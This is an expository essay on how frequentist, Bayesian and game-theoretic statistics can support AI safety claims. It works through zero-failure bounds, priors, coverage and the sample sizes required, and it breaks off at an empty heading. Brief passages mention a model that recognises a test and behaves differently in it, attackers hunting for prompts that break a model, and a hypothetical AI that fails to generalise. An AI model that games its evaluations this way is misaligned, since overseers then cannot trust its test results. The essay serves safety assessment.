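# Bayesian, frequentist and game-theoretic uncertainty as grounds for AI safety claims

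## What a safety claim asserts and what its probability can mean

A quantitative safety claim is a statement that a system will cause a specified harm at no more than a specified rate. Engineers make such claims about aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. An AI developer might claim that a model will produce a catastrophic output less than once in a million queries. The claim is normally part of a safety case, a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting.

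People have long disagreed about what "probability" means, and the disagreement affects what a safety claim is worth. Frequentist statistics ties probability to what would happen over many repetitions, Bayesian statistics to a person's degree of belief, and game-theoretic probability to bets at stated odds.

### The parts of a claim

Suppose a developer draws 10,000 queries independently from a stated population of uses, runs a model on each, and finds no catastrophic output. The developer wants to claim that the model's failure rate p, the probability that one use drawn from that population produces the harmful event, is below one in a million. The evidence falls far short of supporting this claim, because a model with ten times that failure rate would still pass the test about nine times in ten. Before statistics can help, the developer has to settle what the words in the claim refer to.

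"Catastrophic" has no shared definition, so a count of catastrophic events can badly mislead a reader who assumes another field's meaning. In the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, a catastrophic failure condition is one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), a study of errors in openly downloadable language models, uses the word for errors that score 3.0 or more on a severity scale. It reports about 3,000 such errors per million queries for Qwen3-Next-80B and Llama 4 Maverick, and between 53,000 and 63,000 for two much smaller models.

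The definition of failure can also change which model looks safer. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes a test of 9,000 responses per model to 90 prompts, with failure defined in several ways. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, produced gibberish in 6.10% of its responses, while Google's Gemma produced essentially none, so Gemma looks safer if gibberish counts as failure. But Gemma failed to refuse in 14.14% of its responses, a much higher share than GPT-OSS, so it looks less safe if only missing refusals count.

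A person or a program must then decide whether the event occurred. In the *ERRORQUAKE* counts, the judge was a language model. Judges make mistakes, and when a test records no failures, the mistake that matters is overlooking a real one. If a judge misses half of all catastrophic outputs, 10,000 clean verdicts provide roughly as much evidence as 5,000 from a perfect judge.

The unit of exposure is the amount of use that a failure probability refers to, such as one hour or one flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, list several measures that engineers use: failures per hour for a system in continuous control, failures per demand for an emergency shutdown system, the chance of completing a mission without failure, and the share of time a service is available. They point out that flight-control failures are most likely at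 take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour. The choice of unit also matters for an AI agent. If one task takes 500 queries and failures are independent, a failure probability of one in a million per query becomes about one in 2,000 per task.

A failure rate also depends on the population of uses, not just on the software. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of operating systems, whose reliability differs greatly from one site to another. They add that tests predict operational reliability only if the test cases are statistically representative of real use. A language model can produce many different outputs from the same input, so there are two populations to sample, the inputs and the possible outputs for each input. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) warns that evaluations which take one or a few outputs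 per input can miss rare outputs that appear after deployment. In the running example, p averages over both the queries that arrive and the answers the model might generate.

Finally, the tolerated failure rate means little without the volume of use, because the expected number of failures is the rate times the number of queries. At a million queries a day, a rate of one in a million gives about one catastrophic output a day. To expect no more than one a year at that volume, the developer would need a rate below about 2.7 in a billion. The United Nations University summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that people sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, when it had some 700 million weekly users. At that volume, one in a million would mean 2,500 catastrophic outputs a day. The volume is probably higher now, since OpenAI reported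 more than a billion active users in July 2026 (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026).

Civil aviation is far stricter. A catastrophic failure condition should have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. According to FAA guidance, the figure originated in the 1960s, when British regulators certifying Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that 10% of them came from aircraft systems. That left one in ten million for all systems together, which the regulators divided equally among an assumed maximum of a hundred catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft. One in a billion is therefore an allowance for each condition, and the FAA says it is not a goal for the accident rate. Meeting the number is also not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

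Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if 1,000 aircraft flew for 30 years at the aviation failure rate, the chance of at least one such failure would be about 0.1. That implies roughly 100 million flight hours. At its mid-2025 volume, ChatGPT received that many messages in about an hour. A rate that sounds tiny can therefore be unacceptable for a widely used model, although a message is not equivalent to a flight hour and most messages give no opportunity for a disaster.

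### The rate and the confidence in the rate

A complete claim includes a second number, the confidence that the true failure rate is below the tolerated one. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, write this as P(p < y) = 1 − x, where p is the true failure rate, y is the claimed limit on it, and x is the remaining doubt. Retraining a model or adding a filter may change p, while running more tests changes only how sure anyone can be about it.

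People easily confuse the failure rate in a safety claim with the confidence that the claim is true, partly because both are probabilities. Suppose a developer is 95% confident that a system's failure rate is below one in a million. A reader who remembers only "one in a million" has forgotten the 5% chance that the claim is false, which is 50,000 times larger than one in a million.

Bloomfield and colleagues calculated how much that doubt can matter. Suppose an assessor will commit to P(p < y) = 1 − x and to nothing more. The least favourable belief that fits this statement puts probability 1 − x on a failure rate of y itself, and probability x on a system that fails every time. The chance of failure on the next use can then be as high as

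(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

With y at one in a million and x at 5%, the result is just over 5%. To reduce it to one in a million by arguing for a limit ten times stricter, the assessor would need 99.99991% confidence in that limit. The three authors thought it unlikely that real experts would ever express confidence above even 99.999%, or that others would believe them if they did.

The formula is too pessimistic for the running example, because a model that fails every time would have failed on the first of the 10,000 queries. But a milder doubt still raises the chance of failure substantially. Suppose we assign 95% probability to a failure rate of one in a million and the remaining 5% to a rate of one in 10,000, which a clean test of this size does not rule out. The chance of failure on the next query is then about six in a million, and most of it comes from the 5%.

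Bloomfield and colleagues asked twelve safety experts to judge a safety function from a nuclear research project. Three gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that it would fail less than once in a hundred demands, but their beliefs still averaged out to a failure probability of about one in a hundred. Beliefs about small rates are lopsided because the rate cannot fall below zero but can easily be ten or a hundred times higher than the best guess, and those high values pull the average up.

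### Chance and ignorance

The two numbers reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is due to chance variation in what happens, and epistemic uncertainty is due to limited knowledge of something fixed. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, locate the first in the structure under study and the second in the observer. For example, wind loads on a building vary by chance, while an engineer's estimate of their long-run statistics is uncertain because the records are short. More records will improve the estimate but won't reduce the variation in the loads. In the running example, uncertainty about whether the next query ends in catastrophe is aleatory, and uncertainty about the value of p is epistemic.

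The accepted view is that software failure can have a probability because nobody knows beforehand which inputs cause failure or when they will arrive. Bloomfield and colleagues recall that software experts once rejected the notion of software reliability because a conventional program that fails in certain circumstances will fail again whenever those circumstances recur exactly. Language models usually add another source of uncertainty by choosing words partly at random.

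Whether an uncertainty is epistemic or aleatory depends on the analyst. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) calls an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory otherwise. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which is a standard case of chance until someone measures the coin's physical state well enough to predict how it will land. Machine-learning researchers also disagree on how to measure epistemic uncertainty. *Position* (2025) describes a learner that has narrowed its options to two candidate models. A measure based on how much the candidates disagree can show high uncertainty, while one based on how many candidates remain shows almost none. A safety claim can simply treat the arrival of a query and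 the generation of an answer as chance, and p as a fixed but unknown number.

### Three meanings for the confidence

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, held that the frequentist and Bayesian schools were both right but used one word for two different ideas. They kept "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a state of knowledge, and joined the two in what they called "probability of frequency", a curve showing how strongly an assessor believes in each possible long-run frequency. This works well for the rate, which all three accounts can treat as a frequency in the stated population, but the accounts disagree about the confidence.

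The frequentist account treats p as fixed and the data as random. The developer imagines repeating the whole test many times, with 10,000 fresh queries each time, and computing an interval for p by the same procedure. Coverage is the share of those repetitions in which the interval contains the true value of p. A 95% procedure has coverage of at least 95%, whatever the true value is. That percentage describes the procedure rather than any single interval. The interval computed from the actual data either contains p or does not, and coverage alone gives no probability that it does.

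A Bayesian takes the data as given and asks what to believe about p. The probability distribution describes the assessor's uncertainty about p, which is itself fixed. The assessor starts with a prior, which is their degrees of belief about the failure rate before seeing the evidence, and uses Bayes' rule to update it to a posterior, their degrees of belief afterwards. For a test without failures, the rule multiplies the prior weight on each possible value of p by (1 − p)^10,000, the chance of a clean test at that value, and rescales the results to sum to one. The posterior gives the probability that p is below one in a million, which is what most people want to know, but only for someone who started with that prior. One outside check on such probabilities is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so that events given 10% happen about 10% of the time. An assessor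 who has judged many systems might accumulate a record for this check, though very slowly for catastrophes.

The game-theoretic account treats a safety claim as an offer of bets. If a developer claims that p is at most one in a million, a sceptic may bet on failure at the odds that figure implies, so that a winning stake returns a million times its size. Suppose the sceptic starts with wealth of 1 and stakes 0.001 on the next query. If the model fails, wealth rises to about 1,001; otherwise it falls to 0.999. If the claim is true, the sceptic cannot expect to gain by this bet or any sequence of such bets, so large wealth is evidence against the claim. The uncertainty is about the course of play, in which the sceptic chooses each stake after seeing the earlier outcomes but before the next one. The account requires no prior over p and no imagined repetition of the whole test. A sceptic's losses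 are only weak evidence for the claim, however, since the bets may have been poor ones. A developer who wants positive support has to bet against the claim's denial and try to grow wealth at the odds implied by a failure rate of one in a million or more.

### Where the three accounts come under strain

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026), a review of a decade of reform in statistics, proposes that a result supports a claim only when the claim, the way the data were gathered and analysed, and the method's guarantee fit together. AI safety claims make this fit difficult in three places, and each gives us a question to ask about every method.

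The developer has 10,000 clean results and wants to make a claim about events that nobody has seen and that might occur in one query in a million. Kaplan and Garrick argued that even accidents nobody has thought of can be given their own category, and that Bayes' rule can update its probability on the evidence that none has happened so far. The procedure is sound, but with so little data the resulting probability may depend mostly on the prior.

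A safety claim's probability can mislead if its starting assumptions are wrong. Patra and Jha simulated a study of a treatment with no effect, in which researchers checked the data up to 100 times and stopped at the first result under the usual 5% threshold. This produced a false alarm in 37.6% of runs, because the ordinary test assumes that researchers look at the data only once. A betting-style measure built for repeated checks produced false alarms in 2.2% of runs. A Bayesian can go wrong through a bad prior, and all three accounts become less reliable if the judge misses failures or the test queries do not resemble real use.

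Bloomfield and colleagues mention the argument that an attacker's intentions make probabilistic measures of security inappropriate, and they compare it to the old resistance to software reliability. The comparison answers only part of the objection, because p is defined only for the developer's stated population, and an attacker who searches for queries that break a model is not drawing from that population. A model that recognises a test and behaves differently in it causes a similar problem, because its test results do not show how it behaves outside the test.

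## Coverage: what a confidence level promises after tests without failure

When a system passes every test, frequentist statistics can give an upper bound on its failure rate using only the number of tests and an error rate that the developer chooses in advance. The calculation takes one line, but it is harder to say what the resulting confidence level means and to meet the conditions under which it holds.

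### From a clean test to an upper bound

If each query fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n queries all pass is (1 − p)^n. A high failure rate makes a clean test unlikely. The exact binomial method, which C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934, rules out every value of p that would produce so good a result less often than some chosen error rate α, usually 5%. The upper bound U is the value of p at which the chance of a clean test equals α:

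(1 − U)^n = α, so U = 1 − α^(1/n).

For 10,000 clean queries and an α of 5%, U is 0.0002995, or about 3 in 10,000. That is roughly 300 times the developer's target of one in a million.

When U is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − U is close to −U, so U is close to −ln(α)/n. Since −ln(0.05) is about 3.0, the 95% bound after n tests without failure is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 99% bound is roughly 4.6/n.

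The formula can also be solved for the number of clean tests that a target requires. A 95% bound of one in a million requires 2,995,731 clean tests, and a 99% bound requires about 4.6 million. With 10,000 clean tests and the same target, the confidence level is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%.

Statistical software often returns a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% equally between its two ends. This leaves 2.5% for the upper end and raises the bound to 3.7/n. For the same 10,000 queries without a failure, the upper bound is therefore 3.0 in 10,000 with a one-sided interval and 3.7 in 10,000 with a two-sided one. A safety claim limits the failure rate only from above, so the one-sided bound is the natural choice.

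The method also works when failures occur, with U set to the value of p at which the chance of seeing that many failures or fewer equals α. The 95% bound is about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two, so a single failure raises the number of tests needed for a bound of one in a million from 3.0 million to 4.7 million.

### Why the bound needs no prior

The procedure makes a mistake when it gives a bound below the true failure rate. In a test of 10,000 queries, the lowest possible bound is about 3 in 10,000, which is the bound for zero failures. If the true rate is no higher than that bound, the mistake cannot happen. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the test will produce ten failures on average, and the bound will be too low only if four or fewer appear, which happens about 3% of the time. Clopper and Pearson's construction keeps the chance of a mistake at or below 5%, whatever the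 true rate is.

The argument doesn't require anyone to judge how likely each value of p is, because the same limit holds whichever value is true. The guarantee therefore holds even if the assessor has bad judgement. However, the 95% applies to the procedure rather than to the particular model tested.

### The assumptions behind the number

The statistician Andrew Gelman argues in *guarantee is another word for assumption* (2019) that statistical guarantees are fine as long as people recognise the assumptions behind them. The zero-failure bound assumes that the trials are independent, the system doesn't change, the judge identifies failures correctly, and the tests are drawn from the same population as the cases the system will face in use.

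Independence matters because the formula counts each query as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose the developer wrote 1,000 prompts and made ten light paraphrases of each, and that paraphrases of a prompt always pass or fail together. The test then contains 1,000 independent results, and the bound rises to 3 in 1,000. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audits AI developers' published test results and gives examples of counts that do not fit the formula. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task. An Anthropic result counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google reported allowing Gemini between 5 and 30 attempts per challenge. According to the audit, a reported 0% without a denominator or a rounding rule does not establish that there were no events.

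Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that for most software it is unwarranted to assume that a fixed system has the same probability of failure at every trial, because programs have memory and their surroundings change. They describe a program that passes 65,535 tests in a row and fails the next one because a counter overflows. Another program, started on 1 March 2016, runs without error for 35,040 hours and then fails on 29 February 2020 because it cannot handle leap years.

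Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, thinks the restriction is less severe than it looks. Software that returns to a known starting state after each use, as some nuclear protection systems do, often behaves as the mathematics requires. A chatbot that starts every conversation afresh comes close to meeting this condition, but an agent that keeps notes between tasks does not. Changes to the software are a harder problem because, as Daniels and Tudor point out, any change restarts the count of failure-free tests unless someone can show that the earlier results are still valid. A developer who finds a catastrophic output, retrains the model and reruns only the failed query has not properly tested the new model.

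Ladkin also requires that every failure be detected, including those hidden by other failures. Some outcomes may be impossible to judge, and more testing does not resolve them. If the judge cannot classify one output in 10,000, and every such output might be catastrophic, the data remain compatible with a failure rate of one in 10,000 no matter how many queries the developer runs. *agent-risk* (2026), a study of how to assess changes to AI agents, proves more generally that once unresolved outcomes are common enough, a procedure that rarely certifies unsafe systems will also rarely certify safe ones, however many tests are run.

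As for the population, Ladkin describes software with a hidden maintenance mode, switched on by a combination of inputs that never appears in the operating records. A new customer whose inputs otherwise match the records but occasionally include that combination will see failures that the statistics did not predict. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on satellite positioning, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a jammer. Attackers deliberately break the assumption that future inputs will resemble past ones.

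### Sample sizes from aircraft to language models

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used this model to argue that testing could not establish the reliability required in aviation. They treated each input as a trial with a constant failure probability p, so that a system receiving K inputs an hour fails within t hours with probability 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt). If a system may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions, its average time to failure must be about ten billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until the first failure would take 114 years.

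They then examined two ways around the problem. Reliability-growth models extrapolate from the fall in a program's failure rate as programmers remove bugs. In one experimental program, the rate fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, meeting the aviation requirement would mean removing 23 bugs, and the last would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure.

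The other proposed way to avoid impossibly long tests was redundancy. If three separately written versions of a program vote on each answer, and each fails once in a million runs, the vote fails about three times in a trillion, provided the versions fail independently. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, far more failures coincided than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Butler and Finelli concluded that nobody could establish independence at very low failure rates without running those impossibly long tests.

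Their argument also applies to AI safeguards. A model might produce a catastrophic output once in 1,000 queries, and a filter might usually miss one in 1,000 such outputs. The combined failure rate is one in a million only if this model's failures are no harder than usual for the filter to catch.

Industrial standards present the zero-failure arithmetic in tables. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four integrity levels, each covering a tenfold range of failure rates. For functions that operate on demand, the strictest level covers rates from one failure in 100,000 demands to one in 10,000. Daniels and Tudor reproduce the standard's table, which requires 300,000 failure-free demands for 95% confidence, or 460,000 for 99%. Ladkin's table for the same level gives 30,000 and 46,000. Both follow the rule of three, but the standard's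 figures are enough to demonstrate a failure rate of at most one in 100,000, while Ladkin's demonstrate only one in 10,000.

The best-known application is to driverless cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, took as its benchmark the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Google's fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles at the time.

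Kalra and Paddock called the 275 million miles a lower bound, since even good cars will sometimes kill someone. Estimating a similar death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same fleet. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Ladkin (2025) was disappointed that their paper cited neither Butler and Finelli nor Littlewood and Strigini, who had made the case in aerospace more than two decades earlier. In the same exchange, the safety engineer Philip Koopman called the work dated because researchers have since found many more limits on what such a calculation can show.

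Testing a language model is faster than testing a car or an aircraft. Butler and Finelli noted that testers could verify even extreme reliability in a system that rarely receives an input, if they could run the inputs much faster than they arrive in use. Three million queries is less than two minutes of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, so it is feasible to run enough queries to support a claim of at most one failure in a million. It is harder to find three million independent queries that represent real use, and to judge the answers with almost no errors.

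Published safety tests are much smaller than that. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the exact bound to sets of harmful prompts that researchers use to attack models. A test with no harmful outputs on the 520 prompts of AdvBench gives a 95% upper bound on the harm rate of 0.57%, or one in 174. The largest set reviewed, with 2,100 prompts, gives one in 701. The paper also calculates that a model with a true harm rate of one in 1,000 would get through AdvBench without a harmful output 59.4% of the time, and through the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT 73.1% of the time. These figures assume that the prompts are roughly independent. The bounds do not describe everyday use, because an attacker's prompts are not a sample of ordinary queries.

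### Testing for the absence of a dangerous capability

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) turns the same reasoning into a hypothesis test. The test starts by assuming that the model's success rate on a dangerous task is at least p₀, a safety threshold. After n independent trials with k successes, the evaluator may conclude that the rate is below p₀ only if k or fewer successes would be improbable at a rate of exactly p₀. When k is zero, this test gives the same answer as the exact bound. For example, concluding that the rate is below 1% requires 299 trials without a success.

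Their paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, also calculates the test's power, the chance that it clears a model that is below the threshold. Applying these tools to published data, they found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities were underpowered, because the evaluators had run too few trials to support the thresholds their policy claims implied. A safe model could produce such a result, but it would also be unsurprising from a model above the threshold.

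An evaluator who tests many capabilities has more chances to clear one wrongly. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the overall error rate, α, by the number of capabilities, m. With 20 capabilities and an α of 5%, each test must use 0.25%, and the rule of three becomes a rule of six, so each capability needs twice as many clean trials. The Simes correction is less strict. It sorts the p-values (the probability of a result at least this favourable if the capability sits at the threshold) from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with iα/m. It is valid only under some conditions on how the tests depend on one another. These corrections matter most to a developer who announces whichever capabilities pass. A developer who will claim safety only if all 20 pass can test each at the full 5%, because a single dangerous capability is then enough to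 block the claim 95% of the time.

They also propose a sequential test, which can save up to 40% of the trials on average when the capability is absent. After every trial, the evaluator computes how many times more likely the results so far are under a safe rate than under p₀, and stops once this ratio crosses a limit fixed in advance. Suppose the threshold is one in a million and the model's true rate is one in ten million. The developer could plan for 3.0 million clean tests, but about a quarter of the time a failure would appear and the claim could not be made. A plan of 6.3 million tests that tolerates two failures succeeds about 97% of the time. A sequential test can stop at about 3.3 million if no failure has appeared by then, and continue otherwise.

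However, no sequential method can certify a model with fewer than the original 3.0 million trials. A rule that issues a certificate after n clean trials will certify a model whose failure rate is exactly p₀ with probability at least (1 − p₀)^n, and keeping this probability below 5% takes 3.0 million trials. Looking at the data repeatedly also invalidates the ordinary bound, so evaluators who want to stop whenever they like need bounds that stay valid whenever they stop, such as those in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026).

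### Coverage for predictions, and for whom

Conformal prediction extends coverage from an unknown rate to individual predictions. The system gives a set of answers that should include the right one, say, 95% of the time. The developer sets aside n cases with known answers and scores how badly the right answer fits the model's prediction in each. The cutoff is the score in position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up, counting from the smallest. For a new case, the system outputs every answer that scores no higher than the cutoff. If the new case comes from the same source as the others, its right answer's score is equally likely to fall in any position among the n + 1, so the set contains the right answer at least 95% of the time. The argument requires no prior and works even with a poor model, although a poor model will produce large and unhelpful sets.

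The 95% is an average over everyone who uses the system. If coverage is 99% in 90% of cases, it can be only 59% in the remaining 10% and the average is still 95%. People in the smaller group might all speak the same language or ask about the same disease, and they can't tell from the overall figure that their coverage is lower.

An overall failure rate can hide a subgroup in the same way. Suppose one query in 10,000 concerns a particular pathogen, and the model gives a catastrophic answer to 1% of those. These answers contribute one in a million to its overall failure rate. A test of 10,000 random queries would contain about one query on the pathogen, and more than a third of such tests would contain none. If someone thinks of this group, the developer can test it separately, and 300 queries without a catastrophic answer would lower the upper bound on its failure rate to about 1%. Wu, Sima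 and Szpankowski, in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, study when an evaluator can certify a capability in several environments at once. The number of tests required depends on a measure of how much the environments differ.

### Steinhardt's case for guarantees

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, has defended frequentist methods because they offer such guarantees. In *Beyond Bayesians and Frequentists*, he recommended Bayesian methods when a good prior is available and good average performance is enough, and frequentist methods when there is no good prior or the user needs guaranteed performance. Estimating a catastrophic failure rate seems to call for frequentist methods for both reasons.

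His later essay, *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, compares the assumptions and guarantees of the two schools. According to Steinhardt, a Bayesian assumes that the prior generated the data, and is guaranteed to do at least as well as any other method. He thinks this assumption very rarely holds. A typical frequentist assumes that at least one model in some large collection is good, and gets a limit on the error.

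Steinhardt's main example is online learning. Someone bets on a series of horse races after seeing how other people bet. An algorithm can guarantee that this person does almost as well overall as the best of the others, even if there are a billion of them and an adversary chooses the results. If a bettor can lose at most 1 per race, the standard bound for such algorithms limits the extra loss over T races with N other bettors to √(T ln N / 2). With a billion other bettors and 10,000 races, that is about 322, or 3% of the maximum possible loss.

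This shows that frequentist guarantees don't always require independent data or a correct model. It is less useful for rare catastrophes, because it only limits losses relative to the best adviser, who may be bad, and a bound that allows 322 extra losses in 10,000 rounds is useless when each loss is a disaster. A test without failures bounds the failure rate itself, but that bound requires the independence assumption that online learning avoids.

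A commenter on the earlier essay objected that planning for the worst case is hopeless if the possibilities include every conceivable world. In some worlds everyone dies whatever we do, so every choice has an equally bad worst case, which gives no reason to prefer any of them. Steinhardt agreed, and thought that building an AI would probably require Bayesian ideas somewhere. This objection doesn't apply to coverage, which limits the error rate at every value of p but doesn't require choosing actions by their worst outcome.

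Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, raised a different problem in the comments on the later essay. He imagined an AI that produces smiles by making people happy, until it becomes powerful enough to fill the universe with tiny smiling faces instead. He doubted that any guarantee based on past good behaviour would still hold after that change. Steinhardt replied that the system could have the option to consult its programmers for a small penalty, and would choose it whenever it was more than trivially uncertain. He also thought that an agent intelligent enough to act at a human level would cope with new contexts. Neither reply extends a confidence bound beyond the tested system and the tested population.

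### Confidence after the data are seen

Even if every assumption holds, the confidence level may not be how sure we should be of a particular result. In *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2016) object to inferring "we can be 95% sure of this result" from "this procedure is right 95% of the time". Their example is a deliberately silly procedure for estimating an average from two measurements. If the first measurement is larger than the second, the interval contains all numbers, and otherwise it contains none. The procedure has 50% coverage, but anyone who sees the interval knows for certain whether it contains the average.

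Something similar can happen with clean safety tests. Suppose 1,000 developers each test a model with 10,000 queries, and every model has a true failure rate of 4 in 10,000. About 18 of the tests will be clean by luck, and those 18 developers will announce a bound of 3 in 10,000. The others will see at least one failure and get a correct bound, above 4 in 10,000. The procedure's error rate is under 2%, within its stated limit, but every developer with a clean test has announced a false bound. To know how far to trust a clean result, we would need to know how common such models are, and coverage was designed not to depend on that information.

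Jerzy Neyman, who created the theory of confidence intervals, accepted this limit. In 1937 he asked whether, once the limits of an interval have been computed, the probability that the true value lies between them equals the confidence level, and wrote that "the answer is obviously in the negative". He recommended acting as if the value were in the interval, because this policy would seldom go wrong in the long run. The policy is of some use to a regulator who certifies thousands of systems, because it limits the share of unsafe systems that get certified, but it is less useful to someone deciding whether to release one model.

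People often ignore the distinction. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, reports that even people with long research experience misread confidence intervals. Kalra and Paddock explain confidence levels correctly, but Ladkin's 2015 paper describes 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software has the claimed property. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals – A commentary* raises the possibility that some of these distinctions make no practical difference. Whether they matter after a test without failures depends on what else the reader knows about the model, and ignoring them would have badly misled the 18 lucky developers.

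A run of 10,000 clean queries supports the target of one in a million at a confidence level of only 1%. At the usual 95%, coverage permits at most this claim: "Assuming independent queries from the stated population, an unchanged model and a correct judge, we put the failure rate at no more than 3 in 10,000 per query, using a method that sets its bound too low in at most 5% of repeated tests, whatever the true rate."

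## Posterior probability: what a degree of belief promises

Coverage gives no probability that a particular model is safe. A posterior does, but only if the assessor supplies a prior.

### A flat prior and 10,000 clean queries

The simplest prior is flat, meaning that every failure rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand. After 10,000 clean queries, the posterior density is

10,001 × (1 − p)^10,000,

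which statisticians call a Beta(1, 10,001) distribution. More generally, a flat prior and k failures in n queries give Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1).

The probability that the failure rate p is below a limit y is 1 − (1 − y)^10,001. For a limit of one in a million, that is about 1%. The assessor should be 95% sure that p is below 3 in 10,000, and p is as likely to be above 7 in 100,000 as below it. The chance that the next query fails is the posterior mean of p, which is 1 in 10,002.

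The 95% limit is almost identical to the coverage bound, and bringing it down to one in a million again takes about 3.0 million clean queries. But the agreement depends on the flat prior, which is a strange description of anyone's beliefs. It gives even odds that the model fails in more than half of its uses, and only a one-in-a-million chance that it meets the target. The clean test raised that chance about 10,000-fold, to 1%. A prior that favours small rates can give a much more favourable result from the same data. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) gives formulas that allow for other priors and for information about the inputs.

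A posterior also cannot distinguish between models that produced the same evidence. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), 2,000 sampled outputs typically contain no failure, whether they come from a base model or a fine-tuned one. With a flat prior and no failures in the sample, both models get a 1 in 2,002 chance of failing on the next output, so the developer cannot tell whether fine-tuning made failures rarer.

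### Even odds of another run as long

Littlewood and Strigini used this kind of calculation in 1993 to show how little a clean run reveals about extremely reliable systems. They worked in hours of operation. A program with a constant failure rate of λ per hour survives t more hours with probability e^(−λt). If the prior on λ is flat and the program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the posterior density is t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the survival probability over this posterior gives

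P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the result is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has even odds of running for another 1,000.

The same result holds for queries. Under a flat prior, the chance that n queries all pass is 1/(n + 1), so after n clean queries the chance that the next m also pass is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The developer with 10,000 clean queries has even odds of passing another 10,000 and about a 1% chance of passing another million. An aircraft maker would need a billion clean hours of testing, or about 114,000 years, to have even odds of another billion clean hours.

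Littlewood and Strigini admitted that their flat prior was unrealistic, so they also asked what an observer would have to believe beforehand to be satisfied by a short test. Suppose the observer requires a 50% chance, after a 1,000-hour test, that the system will last a million hours. One prior that meets this requirement gives a 45.8% chance before any testing, and another gives 49.9%. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that anyone who believes after so short a test that a system will last a million hours must have believed it at the start.

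This is slightly too strong. Within the family of priors they used, an observer who spreads belief over many orders of magnitude can assign a 25% chance to a million failure-free hours before the test and 50% after it, though half of that final figure still comes from the prior.

A strong prior might come from a developer's record with similar systems. If n earlier products all met their requirement, and the assessor began with a flat prior on the success rate of the method that produced them, the chance that the next one will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, or about 92%, leaving an 8% chance of failure, far above one in a million. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity for software.

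They concluded that no method then available could validate ultra-high dependability in systems relying on complex software. Better statistics would not help much, because the evidence was too scarce. Even if engineers built such a system, they would not know it until after a great deal of use. One response was to certify software on the basis of good development practice instead of a demonstrated failure rate, as civil aviation did. Another was to design the surrounding system to rely less on the software. Under British nuclear guidance, for example, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

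*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a review 20 years later, found the basic message still valid. Requirements had become stricter in some places. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was allowed to fail at most once in a billion demands, a limit a hundred times stricter than Sizewell B's. Computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the doubt then shifted to whether the test equipment and the method of judging correct behaviour could be trusted. Much the same is true of testing language models.

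Littlewood and Strigini also corrected a common misreading of their work, that it set fixed limits such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They replied that the limit depends on the system and on what evidence anyone can collect about it. They said that if they rewrote the paper, they would put more emphasis on confidence in a claim and treat that confidence as a probability too.

### Why anyone wants a posterior

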